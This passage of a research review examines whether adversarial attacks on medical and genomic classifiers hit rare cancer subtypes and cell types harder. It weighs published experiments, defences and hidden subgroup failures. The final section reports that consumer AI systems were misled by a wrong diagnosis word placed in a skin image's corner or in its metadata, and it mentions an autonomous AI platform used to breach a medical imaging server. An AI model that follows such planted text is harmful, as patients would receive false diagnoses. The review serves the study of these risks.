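For each model, the loss of accuracy grows with the imbalance ratio. This does not by itself show that rare subtypes are more vulnerable, because the number of classes also rises, from two to 12. More classes mean more boundaries near each slide, even if all the classes are the same size. The tasks also involve different organs and collections.

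Liu and colleagues report only average accuracy, so their results don't show how much the attack affects each subtype. On kidney cancer, CHIEF loses 3.6 points, and about 10% of the slides are chromophobe. The attack could therefore have caused errors on more than a third of the chromophobe slides and on none of the others. PRISM loses 45.5 points, at least 35 of which must come from the two common subtypes.

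The brain tumour data resemble the long-tailed benchmarks more closely, with 837 slides of the most common type and 32 of embryonal tumours, the rarest. But Liu and colleagues attacked a random sample of 300 slides per task, which would include only about four embryonal tumours, so a breakdown by type would be almost useless for the rarest types.

They do report attack success by class for one task, detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. They attacked only slides that the model had classified correctly. The attacks changed the model's prediction more easily on normal slides than on slides with a tumour, although normal slides were more common (239 to 160). With eight perturbed patches, the accuracy of TITAN and PRISM fell to 36–39%. About 40% of the slides contain a tumour, so a model that labelled almost every slide as a tumour would have roughly this accuracy.

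Liu and colleagues explain that a single patch of tumour is enough to make a whole slide positive. An attacker can therefore change the classification of a normal slide by making one patch look cancerous, whereas a tumour slide may have many other patches that still reveal the tumour. This could also explain why the classifications of healthy X-rays and retinal scans were easier to change. A rare subtype might likewise be harder to attack if its characteristic features appear in many patches, but not if they are confined to a few.

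Larger models didn't resist attack better. CHIEF, the most robust, has about 29 million parameters, compared with 465 million for TITAN and 1.2 billion for PRISM. The three models also differ in training, so this comparison can't establish that size is the cause. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues similarly found that a convolutional network with more parameters and more extensive pretraining was often easier to attack than the smaller one. Pretraining may therefore help a classifier recognise a rare subtype without making its correct answers harder for an attack to change.

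A simple defence, adding random noise of up to 1/255 to every patch, raised PRISM's accuracy on attacked kidney slides from 53% to 89%, almost its accuracy without an attack. Liu and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who accounts for the noise. Noise might also reduce accuracy more for a subtype distinguished by very fine features, and the average would hide this too.

### Larger margins for lung growth patterns

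In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to widen margins directly. Lung adenocarcinoma grows in several patterns that affect prognosis, and their 143 slides cover five of them: lepidic, acinar, papillary, micropapillary and solid.

Their training method gives more weight to slides that the network finds hard to decide. If $d$ is the gap between the two highest class scores, the weight of a slide is

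$$\omega = 1 + \gamma\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\tau_m - d}{\kappa}\right),$$

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $\tau_m$ is the gap below which a slide counts as doubtful, and κ sets how sharply the weight changes. With the largest γ they considered, 1.5, the most doubtful slides count up to 2.5 times as much as the clearest ones. Unlike corrections for class frequency, this helps any slide near a boundary, whether its subtype is rare or common. A second part of the loss draws slides of the same pattern together. A third perturbs the features during training, to keep the network from erasing fine differences between patterns.

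On the original collection, the full method raised one network's accuracy from 91.7% to 95.9%. On slides from another source, accuracy was 78.7%.

These results concern unaltered images. Sabouri Rad and colleagues report no adversarial attack, and the perturbations they use in training change the network's features instead of the pixels. They found that score gaps agreed fairly well with distances to the decision boundary in feature space (rank correlation 0.64 on validation slides), but neither quantity measures how much the pixels must change to alter the prediction.

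The experiment is even less informative about rare patterns. Fewer than ten slides were micropapillary, so Sabouri Rad and colleagues merged them with the papillary ones when they reported results by subtype, which leaves no separate results for the rarest class.

### How cancer subtypes differ from benchmark classes

A rare cancer subtype may be more vulnerable than a rare class in CIFAR-10-LT, where the rarest class, trucks, is comparatively easy to classify. The class most similar to a rare subtype is often another form of the same cancer, so the decision boundary has to separate very similar images. Even without an attack, the network of Sabouri Rad and colleagues classified 11.3% of papillary slides from the second lung collection as acinar.

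A subtype may also have thousands of patches that come from only a handful of patients in one hospital. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (Alshreef, 2026) warns that a model may learn the marks of a scanner or staining process instead of the disease. Most of the HAM10000 images of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, for example, came from one practice. A network that relies on such marks may have high clean accuracy in the hospital that supplied its training images, and an attacker might need to alter only the marks to change its answer. This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

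Labels for medical images are also less certain. Alshreef points out that definitions of some rare breast cancers vary between studies, and a chest physician consulted by Tsai and colleagues thought that one X-ray labelled as diseased was probably normal. Removing images from CIFAR-10 to make a class rare doesn't reproduce this problem, because the remaining labels are as reliable as before. One wrong label matters little among 5,000 examples, but five in a class of 50 could distort the decision boundary considerably. Wrong labels would also make measurements of vulnerability less accurate, because an attack might move a mislabelled image to its true class and still count as a success.

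Other differences favour the cancer subtype. Some rare conditions look distinctive, which probably explains why the network of Tsai and colleagues recognised 75% of vascular lesions and why so few attacks on them succeeded. Pretrained models can also supply features that a network could not learn from a hundred slides. Alshreef cautions that success on common cancers doesn't prove a model is safe for rare ones, and recommends reporting errors separately for each subtype. That recommendation concerns ordinary performance but applies equally to attacks.

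### What a direct test would need

These experiments do not show that rarity makes a cancer subtype easier to attack, because none of them varies how common a subtype is while keeping everything else the same.

Existing kidney cancer slides would be enough for a useful first test. Liu and colleagues trained their small classifiers in five rounds, so each slide can be tested on a classifier that was not trained on it. If researchers attacked all 90 chromophobe slides this way, and the classifiers recognised nearly all of them before the attack, they could estimate conditional attack success to within about ten percentage points. The 32 embryonal brain tumours would allow an estimate only to within about 17 points.

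To separate the effect of rarity from that of chromophobe tumours' appearance, researchers could then make a different subtype rare, for example by cutting clear cell cancer from 537 training slides to 90 or fewer. This would take little compute with the attack of Liu and colleagues, which depends on neither the labels nor the final classifier. Researchers could use the same perturbed slides for every mixture of subtypes and retrain only the small classifier. The test would show how rarity affects that classifier, but not what happens when a subtype is rare in the foundation model's training slides.

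## Rare genomic alterations

In cancer genomics, a rare class can be an uncommon tumour type or a mutation that few tumours carry. Many genomic classifiers take molecular measurements as input, unlike the slide classifiers of the previous section. *Deep learning in cancer genomics and histopathology* (Unger and Kather, 2024) reviews networks that identify a cancer's type from data such as mutations or gene expression (the amount of RNA that cells make from each gene). Other networks predict a mutation from an ordinary stained tissue slide, which works if the mutation changes how the tissue looks. One network, trained on more than 17,000 slides, predicted mutations in genes such as *BRAF*, for which targeted drugs exist. Researchers also train models to judge whether a variant (a departure from a gene's usual sequence) causes disease.

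An attacker can change the mutation a classifier predicts from a slide by altering the slide's pixels, as in the attacks on kidney cancer and brain tumour classifiers. If 2% of tumours had the mutation, the data would have an imbalance ratio of 49 without any thinning of the rare class. Attacks on the molecular data itself raise different problems.

### More genes than patients

Data scarcity is particularly severe in genomics because each patient supplies so many measurements. Kobayashi, Bolatkan and colleagues (2020), in *Fully-Connected Neural Networks with Reduced Parameterization for Predicting Histological Types*, trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer using mutations in 17,961 genes. They trained on 760 of their 950 patients at a time. The first layer of their standard network had about 2.3 million weights, or about 3,000 per training patient. Accuracy was around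 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two types were almost equally common, so class imbalance can't explain the errors.

Lung cancer is common, but a collection for a rare cancer may cover just as many genes per patient and include only a few dozen patients. With 17,961 genes and 40 patients, there would be about 450 features per example, compared with 100 for the scarce class in the nearest-mean example. Kobayashi and colleagues put the typical number of genetic features in the millions, which would make the problem far worse.

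Real data are less extreme than these ratios suggest, because many genes vary together. Researchers also usually select or combine features before training, although Kobayashi and colleagues warn that this can discard features with small effects. A gene that matters only in a rare cancer could easily be discarded, since it may vary little across the whole collection.

### What counts as a small change

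Anyone can see that a perturbed photograph of a truck still shows a truck. Researchers can't check a table of expression values by eye in the same way, so they have to decide what counts as a small perturbation.

Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023), in *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, looked for a perturbation budget that clearly lowered a classifier's accuracy but preserved the groups of cells on a two-dimensional plot. In simulated data, budgets of 1 to 1.2 met both conditions. If they scaled each gene to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, the attack could change every gene's expression by a full standard deviation. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 images is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the pixel values. Because they chose the budget for its effect on accuracy, the classifier was certain to look vulnerable, so only comparisons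 between cell types or training methods are informative.

Someone who can edit the data file can write any number into it. But sequencing yields whole-number counts of RNA molecules, and most counts in a single cell are very low. A slight change to a processed value may therefore not match any possible count, and recomputing the processed values from the raw data would erase the change. Larger changes are easier to explain, because a cell can switch a gene on and a measurement can miss a gene's RNA.

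The smallest possible substitution in a DNA or protein sequence is one letter. In *GenoArmory*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) attacked five DNA models on 26 datasets and defined the perturbation budget as a distance between the original and altered sequences. They note that changing a single letter can have substantial biological consequences. It could turn a harmless variant into a harmful one, in which case a model would be right to change its answer. They measure attack success as the relative drop in accuracy, which is close to conditional attack success, but they report it for each model and dataset, not for each class.

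Changes in gene expression can also alter a sample's correct class. *Cellular State Transformations using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a search for changes that turn one tissue state into another, such as healthy into diseased, and contrasts this with "meaninglessly fooling a neural network". An attack on expression data is convincing only if the cell or tumour would still belong to its original class after the change.

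### Thirty-three cancer types in one class

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024), in *FIMBA*, attacked models of gene expression without using their gradients. For each sample, their attack does the following:

1. Find the most similar sample among those that the model misclassifies.
2. Rank the genes by their influence on the model's predictions.
3. Move the values of the most influential genes almost all the way to those of the misclassified sample.

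Two models based on decision trees and three neural networks were tested on two tasks. One was to distinguish 10,506 cancer samples from 8,167 non-cancerous ones, and the other was to detect COVID-19 in 34,233 positive and 15,767 negative samples. Accuracy fell faster once the attack altered more than about 400 genes. On the cancer data, the tree-based models stopped losing accuracy at 500 to 600 altered genes, while the neural networks kept getting worse.

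For comparison, they ran one of the automatic versions of PGD on the neural networks. This attack reduced accuracy on the cancer data to between 0.1% and 12.1%, but it could change each value by up to a quarter of its range, about eight times as much as a budget of 8/255 allows.

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi measured how easily someone could detect their attack by treating the expression values as a signal and comparing its frequencies before and after. On the cancer data, the similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.01 for random changes. But the order of genes in a table is arbitrary, so these frequencies have no clear biological meaning. A better check would be to test whether genes that normally rise together still do so after the attack.

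The results include separate counts of false positives and false negatives, but neither class is rare in either task, with imbalance ratios of only 1.3 and 2.2. The Cancer Genome Atlas, which supplied much of the cancer data, covers 33 cancer types, and Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi merged them into one positive class. The attack could have succeeded on every sample of a rare type, or on none, without changing the totals much.

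The COVID-19 data may be scarcer than they look, because each sample is a single cell. The samples come from a collection of about 116,000 cells from 19 people who had died of the disease and seven others, so thousands of negative samples represent at most seven people.

### Common and rare cell types

Single-cell data seem better suited to testing the claim about rare classes, because one tissue sample contains both common and rare cell types. In *adverSCarial*, Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025) attacked five cell-type classifiers using four datasets: 2,700 blood cells, 10,623 cells from breast cancer that had spread to a lymph node, 10,016 cells from breast cancer that had spread to the liver, and 10,790 fetal kidney cells.

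Fievet and colleagues' attacks alter a gene in every cell of a group at once and succeed if the classifier changes the group's label. The simplest attack sets one gene to the 1st or 99th percentile of its values, which imitates switching it off or on. Testing 20,000 genes separately would take about 55 hours. The researchers instead alter the genes in 100 batches and repeatedly halve any batch that changes the label, which finds a vulnerable gene in under 20 minutes.

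The classifier scType identifies cells by comparing them with a fixed list of marker genes. Switching on the gene *ICAM1* alone made it label a group of B cells, a type of immune cell, as cells that line blood vessels. Yet it kept the correct label when an attack switched on 99.5% of all genes but spared a few important ones. The number of altered genes is therefore a poor measure of a perturbation's severity.

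The other classifiers were much harder to fool by changing one gene's value. A random forest withstood every single-gene attack. A neural network withstood attacks that used realistic values but had about 200,000 weaknesses to values far outside the measured range, which ordinary quality checks should catch.

Fievet and colleagues report results by cell type but don't relate them to how common each type is. With scType, platelets were the most resistant, although the blood collection contains only a few of them. This is a weak counterexample to the claim that rare classes are easier to attack, because scType takes its markers from a database and doesn't need many platelets in the data to identify them.

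Another of their attacks alters one gene at a time until the label changes, so the number of altered genes roughly measures the margin. The table shows the attack's results at the same strength for four groups of cells.

| Group of cells | Cells | Genes altered: support vector machine | Genes altered: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD8 T cells, blood | 139 | 10 | 151 |
| Macrophages, liver | 205 | 28 | 1,806 |
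| Smooth muscle cells, lymph node | 389 | 17 | 2,121 |
| Mesenchymal cells, kidney | 2,559 | 20 | 1,109 |

The smallest group was the easiest to attack on both classifiers, but the largest group was easier to attack than the macrophages. Each group also comes from a different collection. Resemblance between cell types could explain the result for CD8 T cells, because the attacks caused them to be misclassified as natural killer cells and another kind of T cell, both close relatives.

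The design also removed much of the imbalance between cell types. Fievet and colleagues trained the random forest and the neural network on 100 cells of each type, generating artificial cells when a type had fewer. They dropped two types from the liver collection because it had only seven cells of one and nine of the other.

### Making cell types rare on purpose

Sadria and colleagues varied class size in a simulated dataset of 2,700 cells of nine types. They removed 75% to 85% of the cells from three types and trained a neural network on the rest. Adding perturbed cells to the training data made the network more robust on every type, including the three reduced ones. If all types were equally common at first, the reduced types kept about 45 to 75 cells each, and the largest types were at most about seven times the size of the smallest.

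This is encouraging for adversarial training, but it doesn't show whether the reduced types were easier to attack in the first place. Testing that would require measuring accuracy on each type with and without an attack, and simulated cells are easy enough to generate that each type could be made rare in turn.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. On the full simulated data, accuracy under attack rose from as low as 30% to almost 100%. But Sadria and colleagues describe using the original network to generate the perturbed cells and then retraining, which differs from standard adversarial training. The retrained network may therefore be more resistant to perturbations designed for the original network than to new ones.

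They also attacked a published type of network on 15,603 human brain cells of 75 types, and F1 scores fell steeply for every type. Under such a strong attack, the scores of common and rare types can differ only slightly, and the test set averaged only about 42 cells per type.

Rare cell types might have another weakness, with no counterpart in the experiments on photographs. Some programs revise a cell's label based on similar cells in the same sample. In *CohortHijack*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) left the target cell unchanged and removed some of the other cells. In one collection, their best search changed the labels of 24% of targets for one classifier, and half of the successful attacks removed at most 0.64% of the cells. They chose targets that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, so the rate for all cells would presumably be lower.

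Vashagh and Vashagh's program used the 25 nearest cells. If a sample contains only ten cells of a type, each can have at most nine neighbours of its own type, and removing a few might be enough to change its label. Rarity in the sample would then matter even if the training data contained thousands of such cells. This is a conjecture, since they excluded types with fewer than 30 cells and reported averages over all the targets.

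### Harmful and harmless variants

Zhan and Moore (2025), in *SafeGenes*, attacked models that judge whether a variant causes one of two kinds of inherited heart disease: cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, or arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. The models build on ESM, a family of networks trained on protein sequences to predict hidden amino acids. For a protein sequence $s$ with amino acids $s_1, \dots, s_L$, the model computes

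$$\text{PLL}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(x_i = s_i \mid s),$$

which is higher for more plausible sequences. The score of a variant is the absolute difference between this value for the usual protein and for the altered one. A high score means that the variant is probably pathogenic, or disease-causing, and a low one that it is probably benign.

Zhan and Moore perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent amino acids inside the network. A perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no real amino acid, so no patient could have such a variant and no laboratory could produce it. An attacker would need access to the model's internal calculations.

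The attack lowered the AUROC for arrhythmia from 0.80 to 0.78 with a single gradient step. For cardiomyopathy, the paper reports a drop from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another. The scores of pathogenic variants changed more than those of benign ones. Zhan and Moore interpret this as a sign that the model represents pathogenic variants less robustly. But the score can't be negative, and benign variants already had scores near zero, so their scores could not fall much.

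Their strongest attack adds ten artificial elements to the start of each sequence and tunes them to raise the scores of benign variants. It lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the model finds pathogenic variants without false alarms, from 0.83 to 0.79 for arrhythmia and from 0.69 to 0.65 for cardiomyopathy. The scores of pathogenic variants hardly changed, but the attack targeted only benign variants, so this difference doesn't show that benign variants are more vulnerable. *Biosecurity-Aware AI* (2025), which uses the same kind of attack, confirms that the tuning used no pathogenic examples.

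It is also doubtful whether this counts as an adversarial perturbation. Zhan and Moore say in one place that the attack retrains the whole model along with the added elements, and in another that it changes only the added elements. *Biosecurity-Aware AI* describes retraining the whole model. An attacker who can retrain the whole model does not need to perturb the input.

Zhan and Moore tested scarcity more directly by training the cardiomyopathy model on different fractions of the data and attacking it each time. The model performed better with more data, both with and without the attack, but the attack lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by a similar amount at every training size, about three to five percentage points. They describe this as increasing robustness, but scarcity made the model worse without clearly making it easier to attack. Pretraining on other proteins may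 be the reason. The experiment also did not make one class scarcer than the other.

The variants in these datasets are rare among people, but neither class is necessarily rare in the training data. The labels also depend on the disease. *Disease-specific variant pathogenicity prediction significantly improves variant interpretation in inherited cardiac conditions*, which describes the source of the variants, explains that a variant that causes one inherited disorder may be benign for another.

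### A rare cancer that was easy to recognise

Models can sometimes classify rare cancers accurately from genomic data. In *Robust Prediction and Biomarker Discovery in Rare Cancers Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Madasamy (2025) expected models to do poorly on glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, but they were accurate. Madasamy then asked whether this accuracy reflected real biology or an artefact of the data.

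Madasamy removed the signals of broad cancer pathways step by step and looked for genes associated only with glioblastoma. The most influential genes matched those that earlier experiments had linked to these brain tumours, which supports a biological explanation. The match doesn't rule out an artefact, because a model can use relevant genes and also rely on differences in how laboratories processed the samples. If the other cancers came from other organs, the model might have recognised brain tissue as much as the tumour.

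The result is evidence that clean accuracy on a rare cancer need not be low. It doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on that cancer under attack, because a classifier can recognise a scarce class well and still be easy to fool, as in the nearest-mean example. Relying on a processing artefact would add the same risk as relying on scanner marks in slides.

### How much is inference

Attacks can mislead genomic classifiers, although many of the perturbations are large or biologically impossible. The claim that rare classes are easier to attack is still an inference from image benchmarks and theory. None of these experiments compares conditional attack success between common and rare classes while controlling for how hard each class is to classify.

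The inference is most plausible for a network trained from scratch on thousands of genes from a few dozen patients, because its representation of the rare class would be very noisy. It is weaker for a model like ESM, which learned its features from other proteins, and weaker still for scType, which uses markers from a database.

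## How uncommon conditions come to be misdiagnosed

Patients with an uncommon condition are most at risk when most of a classifier's errors are towards a common diagnosis. This happens when the imbalance between common and rare cases shifts the classifier's decision boundary. Doctors may not question the result because they expect to see the common diagnosis often, and the errors hardly change overall accuracy.

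An example with invented numbers shows how little overall accuracy can change when an attack affects a rare class. A classifier assesses 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a rare condition. It correctly diagnoses 70 of those 100 and 95% of the other 9,900. Its errors include giving the rare diagnosis to 99 patients who don't have the condition. An attack then overturns half of the correct rare diagnoses and changes nothing else, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.35 percentage points.

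| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.75% | 94.40% |
| Sensitivity (share of rare cases found) | 70% | 35% |
| Share of rare diagnoses that are right | 41% | 26% |

Accuracy typically differs by about 0.3 percentage points between two separate groups of 10,000 patients by chance alone, which is nearly as much as this attack lowers it. The attack lowers balanced accuracy much more, from 82.5% to 65%. The hospital might also notice that the number of rare diagnoses had dropped from 169 to 134. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, the number would drop from about 17 to 13, which could easily happen by chance.

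A classifier's errors can fall mostly on one class even without an adversarial attack. In *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested three consumer AI systems on 26 moles and 26 melanomas. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every mole correctly but missed 22 of the melanomas, which gave it an accuracy of 58%. If melanomas made up 1% of the lesions, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 99%.

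### Where universal perturbations send images

Attacks don't always push images towards the common class. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) tested universal perturbations, single patterns that change a network's answer for most of the images they are added to. They started each one with a blank pattern, took training images in random order and repeatedly added a small gradient step. They limited the pattern's Euclidean length to 4% of an average image's for skin lesions and chest X-rays, and to 6% for retinal scans.

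The table gives results for one type of network, Inception V3. For comparison, Hirano and colleagues also added random patterns of the same length.

| Images | Training images per class | Labels changed by universal pattern | Labels changed by random pattern | New label for most images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 76 to 4,689 | 92.2% | 14.1% | Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, or dermatofibroma |
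| Retinal scans | 1,960 | 70.2% | 1.0% | Abnormal growth of blood vessels |
| Chest X-rays | 900 | 81.7% | 2.4% | The opposite label (pneumonia or normal) |

Only the skin collection, HAM10000, had classes of unequal size, and there the pattern drove images into two of the three smallest.

Hirano and colleagues suggest that this follows from the attack's objective, which is to change as many labels as possible. About two-thirds of the test images show moles, so a pattern that made the network label every image a mole would change only about a third of the labels. One that made it label every image a dermatofibroma could change nearly 99%. This explains why the attack avoided moles, but it doesn't fully explain the choice of new label. Labeling every image a melanoma could have changed almost 90%, and another network, VGG16, classified most of the perturbed images as benign keratosis.

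Class frequency can't explain the retinal and chest results, because Hirano and colleagues trained those networks on equal numbers of images from each class. Abnormal vessel growth was the second most common class in the original retinal collection, but the balanced training set removed that difference in frequency. A different network classified most of the perturbed retinal scans as diabetic swelling instead.

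Retraining the skin network on perturbed images also changed which diagnosis it most often gave them. After three rounds, a new pattern made the network classify most images as actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease. After four rounds the most common diagnosis was benign keratosis, and after five it was melanoma. The fifth pattern still changed 82% of the labels.

An attacker can also choose which class the network predicts. With patterns of half the magnitude, Hirano and colleagues made the Inception V3 network classify 93% of skin images as moles or, with a different pattern, 94% as melanomas. However, the network labeled 66% of images as moles even with a random pattern. Of the images that did not already receive the target label, the patterns converted about 80% to moles and 94% to melanomas. By this measure, melanoma was the easier target in four of the seven networks they tested and moles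 were clearly easier in two, although moles were six times as common. The researchers had repeated images from the smaller classes during training, which may have moved the decision boundary away from the rare classes.

Tsai and colleagues' one-pixel attack on the same collection almost never produced the label "dermatofibroma". The attack searched for a separate change to each image, so it could succeed by crossing whichever class boundary was nearest, whereas a universal pattern has to work on thousands of images at once. It is therefore reasonable to expect models to mistake rare classes for common ones on unaltered images and under attacks that target the nearest boundary, but not under every attack.

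### Subtypes hidden inside a broad label

A rare subtype of a disease may not have its own class label. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues use "hidden stratification" to mean that a label contains unrecognised subsets of cases. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours. If the test labels don't distinguish them, a classifier can miss most of the rarer kind and still score well.

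In one study, a network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The network had found only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of fractures with subtle signs. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but accounted for about seven of the 12 that the network missed. Rarity can't be the only reason, because subtrochanteric fractures, which occur farther down the bone, were rarer still, with 29 cases, and the network found 95.7% of them. That rate was not significantly different from its overall result.

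In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a common abnormality was harder to detect than a rarer one, the opposite of what would be expected from their frequency. Metal implants and other hardware appeared in 11% of the images and were the easiest abnormality to detect, with an AUROC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% and was the hardest, with an AUROC of 0.76. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the disease's subtle signs and to poor labels, since the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

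One worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In one large collection, 80% of the test X-rays with a pneumothorax also showed a chest drain, the usual treatment. A network trained to detect the condition had an AUROC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC of 0.87 does not show that the network does worse on untreated cases, which are the ones that can kill.

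None of these tests involved an attack, but an attack's damage to a hidden subtype would also be easy to miss. If an attack made the hip network miss all 29 subtrochanteric fractures, the network's sensitivity for hip fractures would fall only from 98.1% to about 94%. A researcher who measured conditional attack success for the class "hip fracture" would conclude that the network was fairly robust.

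Software can search for groups of patients whose condition a model often misses. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts and used clustering to divide 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups. The network's sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it detected, was 47% overall but ranged from 10% to 98% between groups. When they grouped patients by recorded details such as age, sex and race, it ranged only from 39% to 60%. In the group with 10% sensitivity, mostly men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89%, slightly above the average for all patients.

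Some of that range comes from the method, because Bissoto and colleagues formed the groups partly from the network's own predictions. A group of images that the network almost always classifies as positive will have high sensitivity and many false alarms. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the network correctly classified only 2% of normal hearts. AUROC is less affected, and only one group's AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images.

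Clustering is still useful because developers may not have recorded the feature that defines a failing group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always match the information developers have about their images. A hospital that reports results by age and sex may therefore overlook a subtype that its classifier nearly always misses.

### Cancers of unknown primary

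Sometimes doctors find metastases but can't find the tumour they came from. These cancers of unknown primary make up 1–2% of all cancers. Researchers have trained models to predict the organ of origin, using tumours whose origin is known. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into cancers of unknown primary diagnosis and treatment*, review the results. Only a few of the models have been tried on patients with an unknown primary, and accuracy was lower for them:

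| Model's input | Cancer types | Accuracy, known origin | Accuracy, unknown primary (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genomes (CUPL) | 35 | about 90% | 58% (141) |
| Whole genomes (CUPPA) | 29 | 84% | 68% (72) |
| Tissue slides (TOAD) | 18 | 80% | 61% (317) |
| Cells from fluid around the lungs or in the abdomen (TORCH) | 5 | 82.6% | 78.8% (391) |

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to class imbalance. Common cancers dominate the public collections used for training, while rare tumours make up a far larger share of cases among patients with an unknown primary. If so, a model's average accuracy on the training collection's mix of cancers overstates its accuracy in the clinic, even if its accuracy on each type stays the same.

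The mix of cancer types would have to change a great deal to explain the whole loss. CUPL's accuracy fell by 32 percentage points. If its accuracy on each type had stayed the same, the share of patients with rare types would have to be at least 32 points higher among those with an unknown primary. A difference of 32 points would be enough only if the model always recognised common cancers and never recognised rare ones. If it recognised 95% of common cancers and 45% of rare ones, the share would have to be 64 points higher.

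Other causes probably contribute. Chen and colleagues point out that tumours can change as they spread, so a metastasis may no longer resemble the tumours in the training data. The reference diagnoses are also uncertain, because a panel of experts usually has to infer where the cancer began. If a panel chose the wrong organ for one patient in five, a perfect model would appear only 80% accurate.

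The review doesn't break down the errors, so it doesn't show whether the models mistook rare cancers mainly for common ones. None of the tests included an attack. The tests do show that errors on rare tumours could matter much more in practice than on a test set with few of them.

One safeguard is to withhold a model's low-confidence predictions. OncoNPC, which uses the sequences of several hundred genes, made high-confidence predictions for only 41% of 971 patients with cancer of unknown primary. Withholding the rest could prevent some wrong diagnoses, though patients with rare tumours may be the least likely to get a prediction. An attacker could also undermine this safeguard with a perturbation that raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

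### Random noise, blur and a new scanner

Small margins would matter even without an attacker if ordinary noise could push images across them, but random noise is much less effective at this than a chosen perturbation. In Hirano and colleagues' tests on retinal scans, random patterns changed 1.0% of labels, while a universal pattern of the same magnitude changed 70.2%.

The reason is that an image can change in many directions, but only movement towards the boundary brings it closer to an error. A random change is spread across all of these directions. The colour images in that experiment have 268,203 values each, so near a flat boundary, a random change typically moves an image towards or away from the boundary by only about a five-hundredth of the change's length.

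In the nearest-mean example, the attack reduced accuracy on the scarce class from 99.8% to 46%. A random change of the same length would leave accuracy at 99.8%.

Random patterns changed 14.1% of the labels on skin images. The skin network was less accurate than the other two, so more of its images probably lay close to a boundary between classes. Images of rare lesions may have been more likely to change label, but Hirano and colleagues don't break down these changes by class.

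Real faults in images, such as blur or a change in brightness, usually alter many pixels in a coordinated way rather than at random. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) measured how often two networks still classified colorectal tissue images correctly, among nine classes, after random amounts of such damage. One network classified 90.7% of undamaged images correctly, but only 66% with poor focus and 40% with motion blur. With changes in brightness, it was correct 63% to 77% of the time, depending on whether the images were made lighter or darker. Both networks resisted changes in staining relatively well.

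Blur removes detail, so even a network with wide margins could fail when the fine structure of the tissue is no longer visible. These figures therefore don't show that blur crosses the same small margins as an attack. The larger network was more accurate on undamaged images but hardly better with motion blur (41%). Zhang and colleagues give no results by class, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy falls more for rare classes.

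A new scanner or staining process could be more dangerous to a rare class than random noise is, because it may shift every image in the same direction. Suppose a classifier separates two classes that both follow bell curves, and recognises 70% of the rare class and 95% of the common one. If a new scanner moves all images half a standard deviation towards the common side, accuracy falls to 51% on the rare class and rises to 98.4% on the common one. With 100 rare cases among 10,000 patients, overall accuracy would rise from 94.75% to 97.9%, so a hospital that checked only the average would conclude that the new scanner had improved its classifier.

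A shift in the other direction would improve detection of the rare class but cause many more false alarms, which staff would probably notice. Chen and colleagues list differences in scanners, staining and tissue fixation among the reasons pathology models do worse in other hospitals. Ordinary variation can therefore produce systematic errors on a rare condition, although random noise alone is unlikely to.

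### Attacks on systems in use

There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone altering a medical image to mislead a diagnostic system in use. Inside Telecom's *Hacked images can fool algorithms that detect cancer*, which covered a 2021 experiment on mammograms, said no such attack was known to have happened. A successful attack might go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

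Attackers appear able to gain access to medical images. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks. According to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *黑客利用AI工具发现医疗软件零日漏洞，成功控制目标服务器* (2026), criminals used an autonomous AI platform to find an unknown flaw in a medical imaging application and took control of the server. Someone who controls such a server might be able to alter its images, but the takeover isn't evidence that anyone did.

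An attacker would also need to know a lot about the classifier. Hirano and colleagues built universal patterns for one network and tested them on other types of network. The patterns changed about 45% of labels for skin images, but only about 10% for chest X-rays and 2% for retinal scans. But developers often start from the same few public networks, so an attacker may be able to build a close copy of the classifier.

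Attacks on consumer AI systems may not need such preparation. Güler and colleagues added the wrong diagnosis, "benign" or "malign", as a single word in a corner of each skin image or in the file's metadata. The accuracy of all three systems fell from about 60% to between 0% and 2%, while their stated confidence changed little. The attack uses text rather than small changes to pixels, and the attacker must know the true diagnosis. Moles and melanomas were equally common in the test, so it doesn't show whether rarity makes a condition more vulnerable to this attack.

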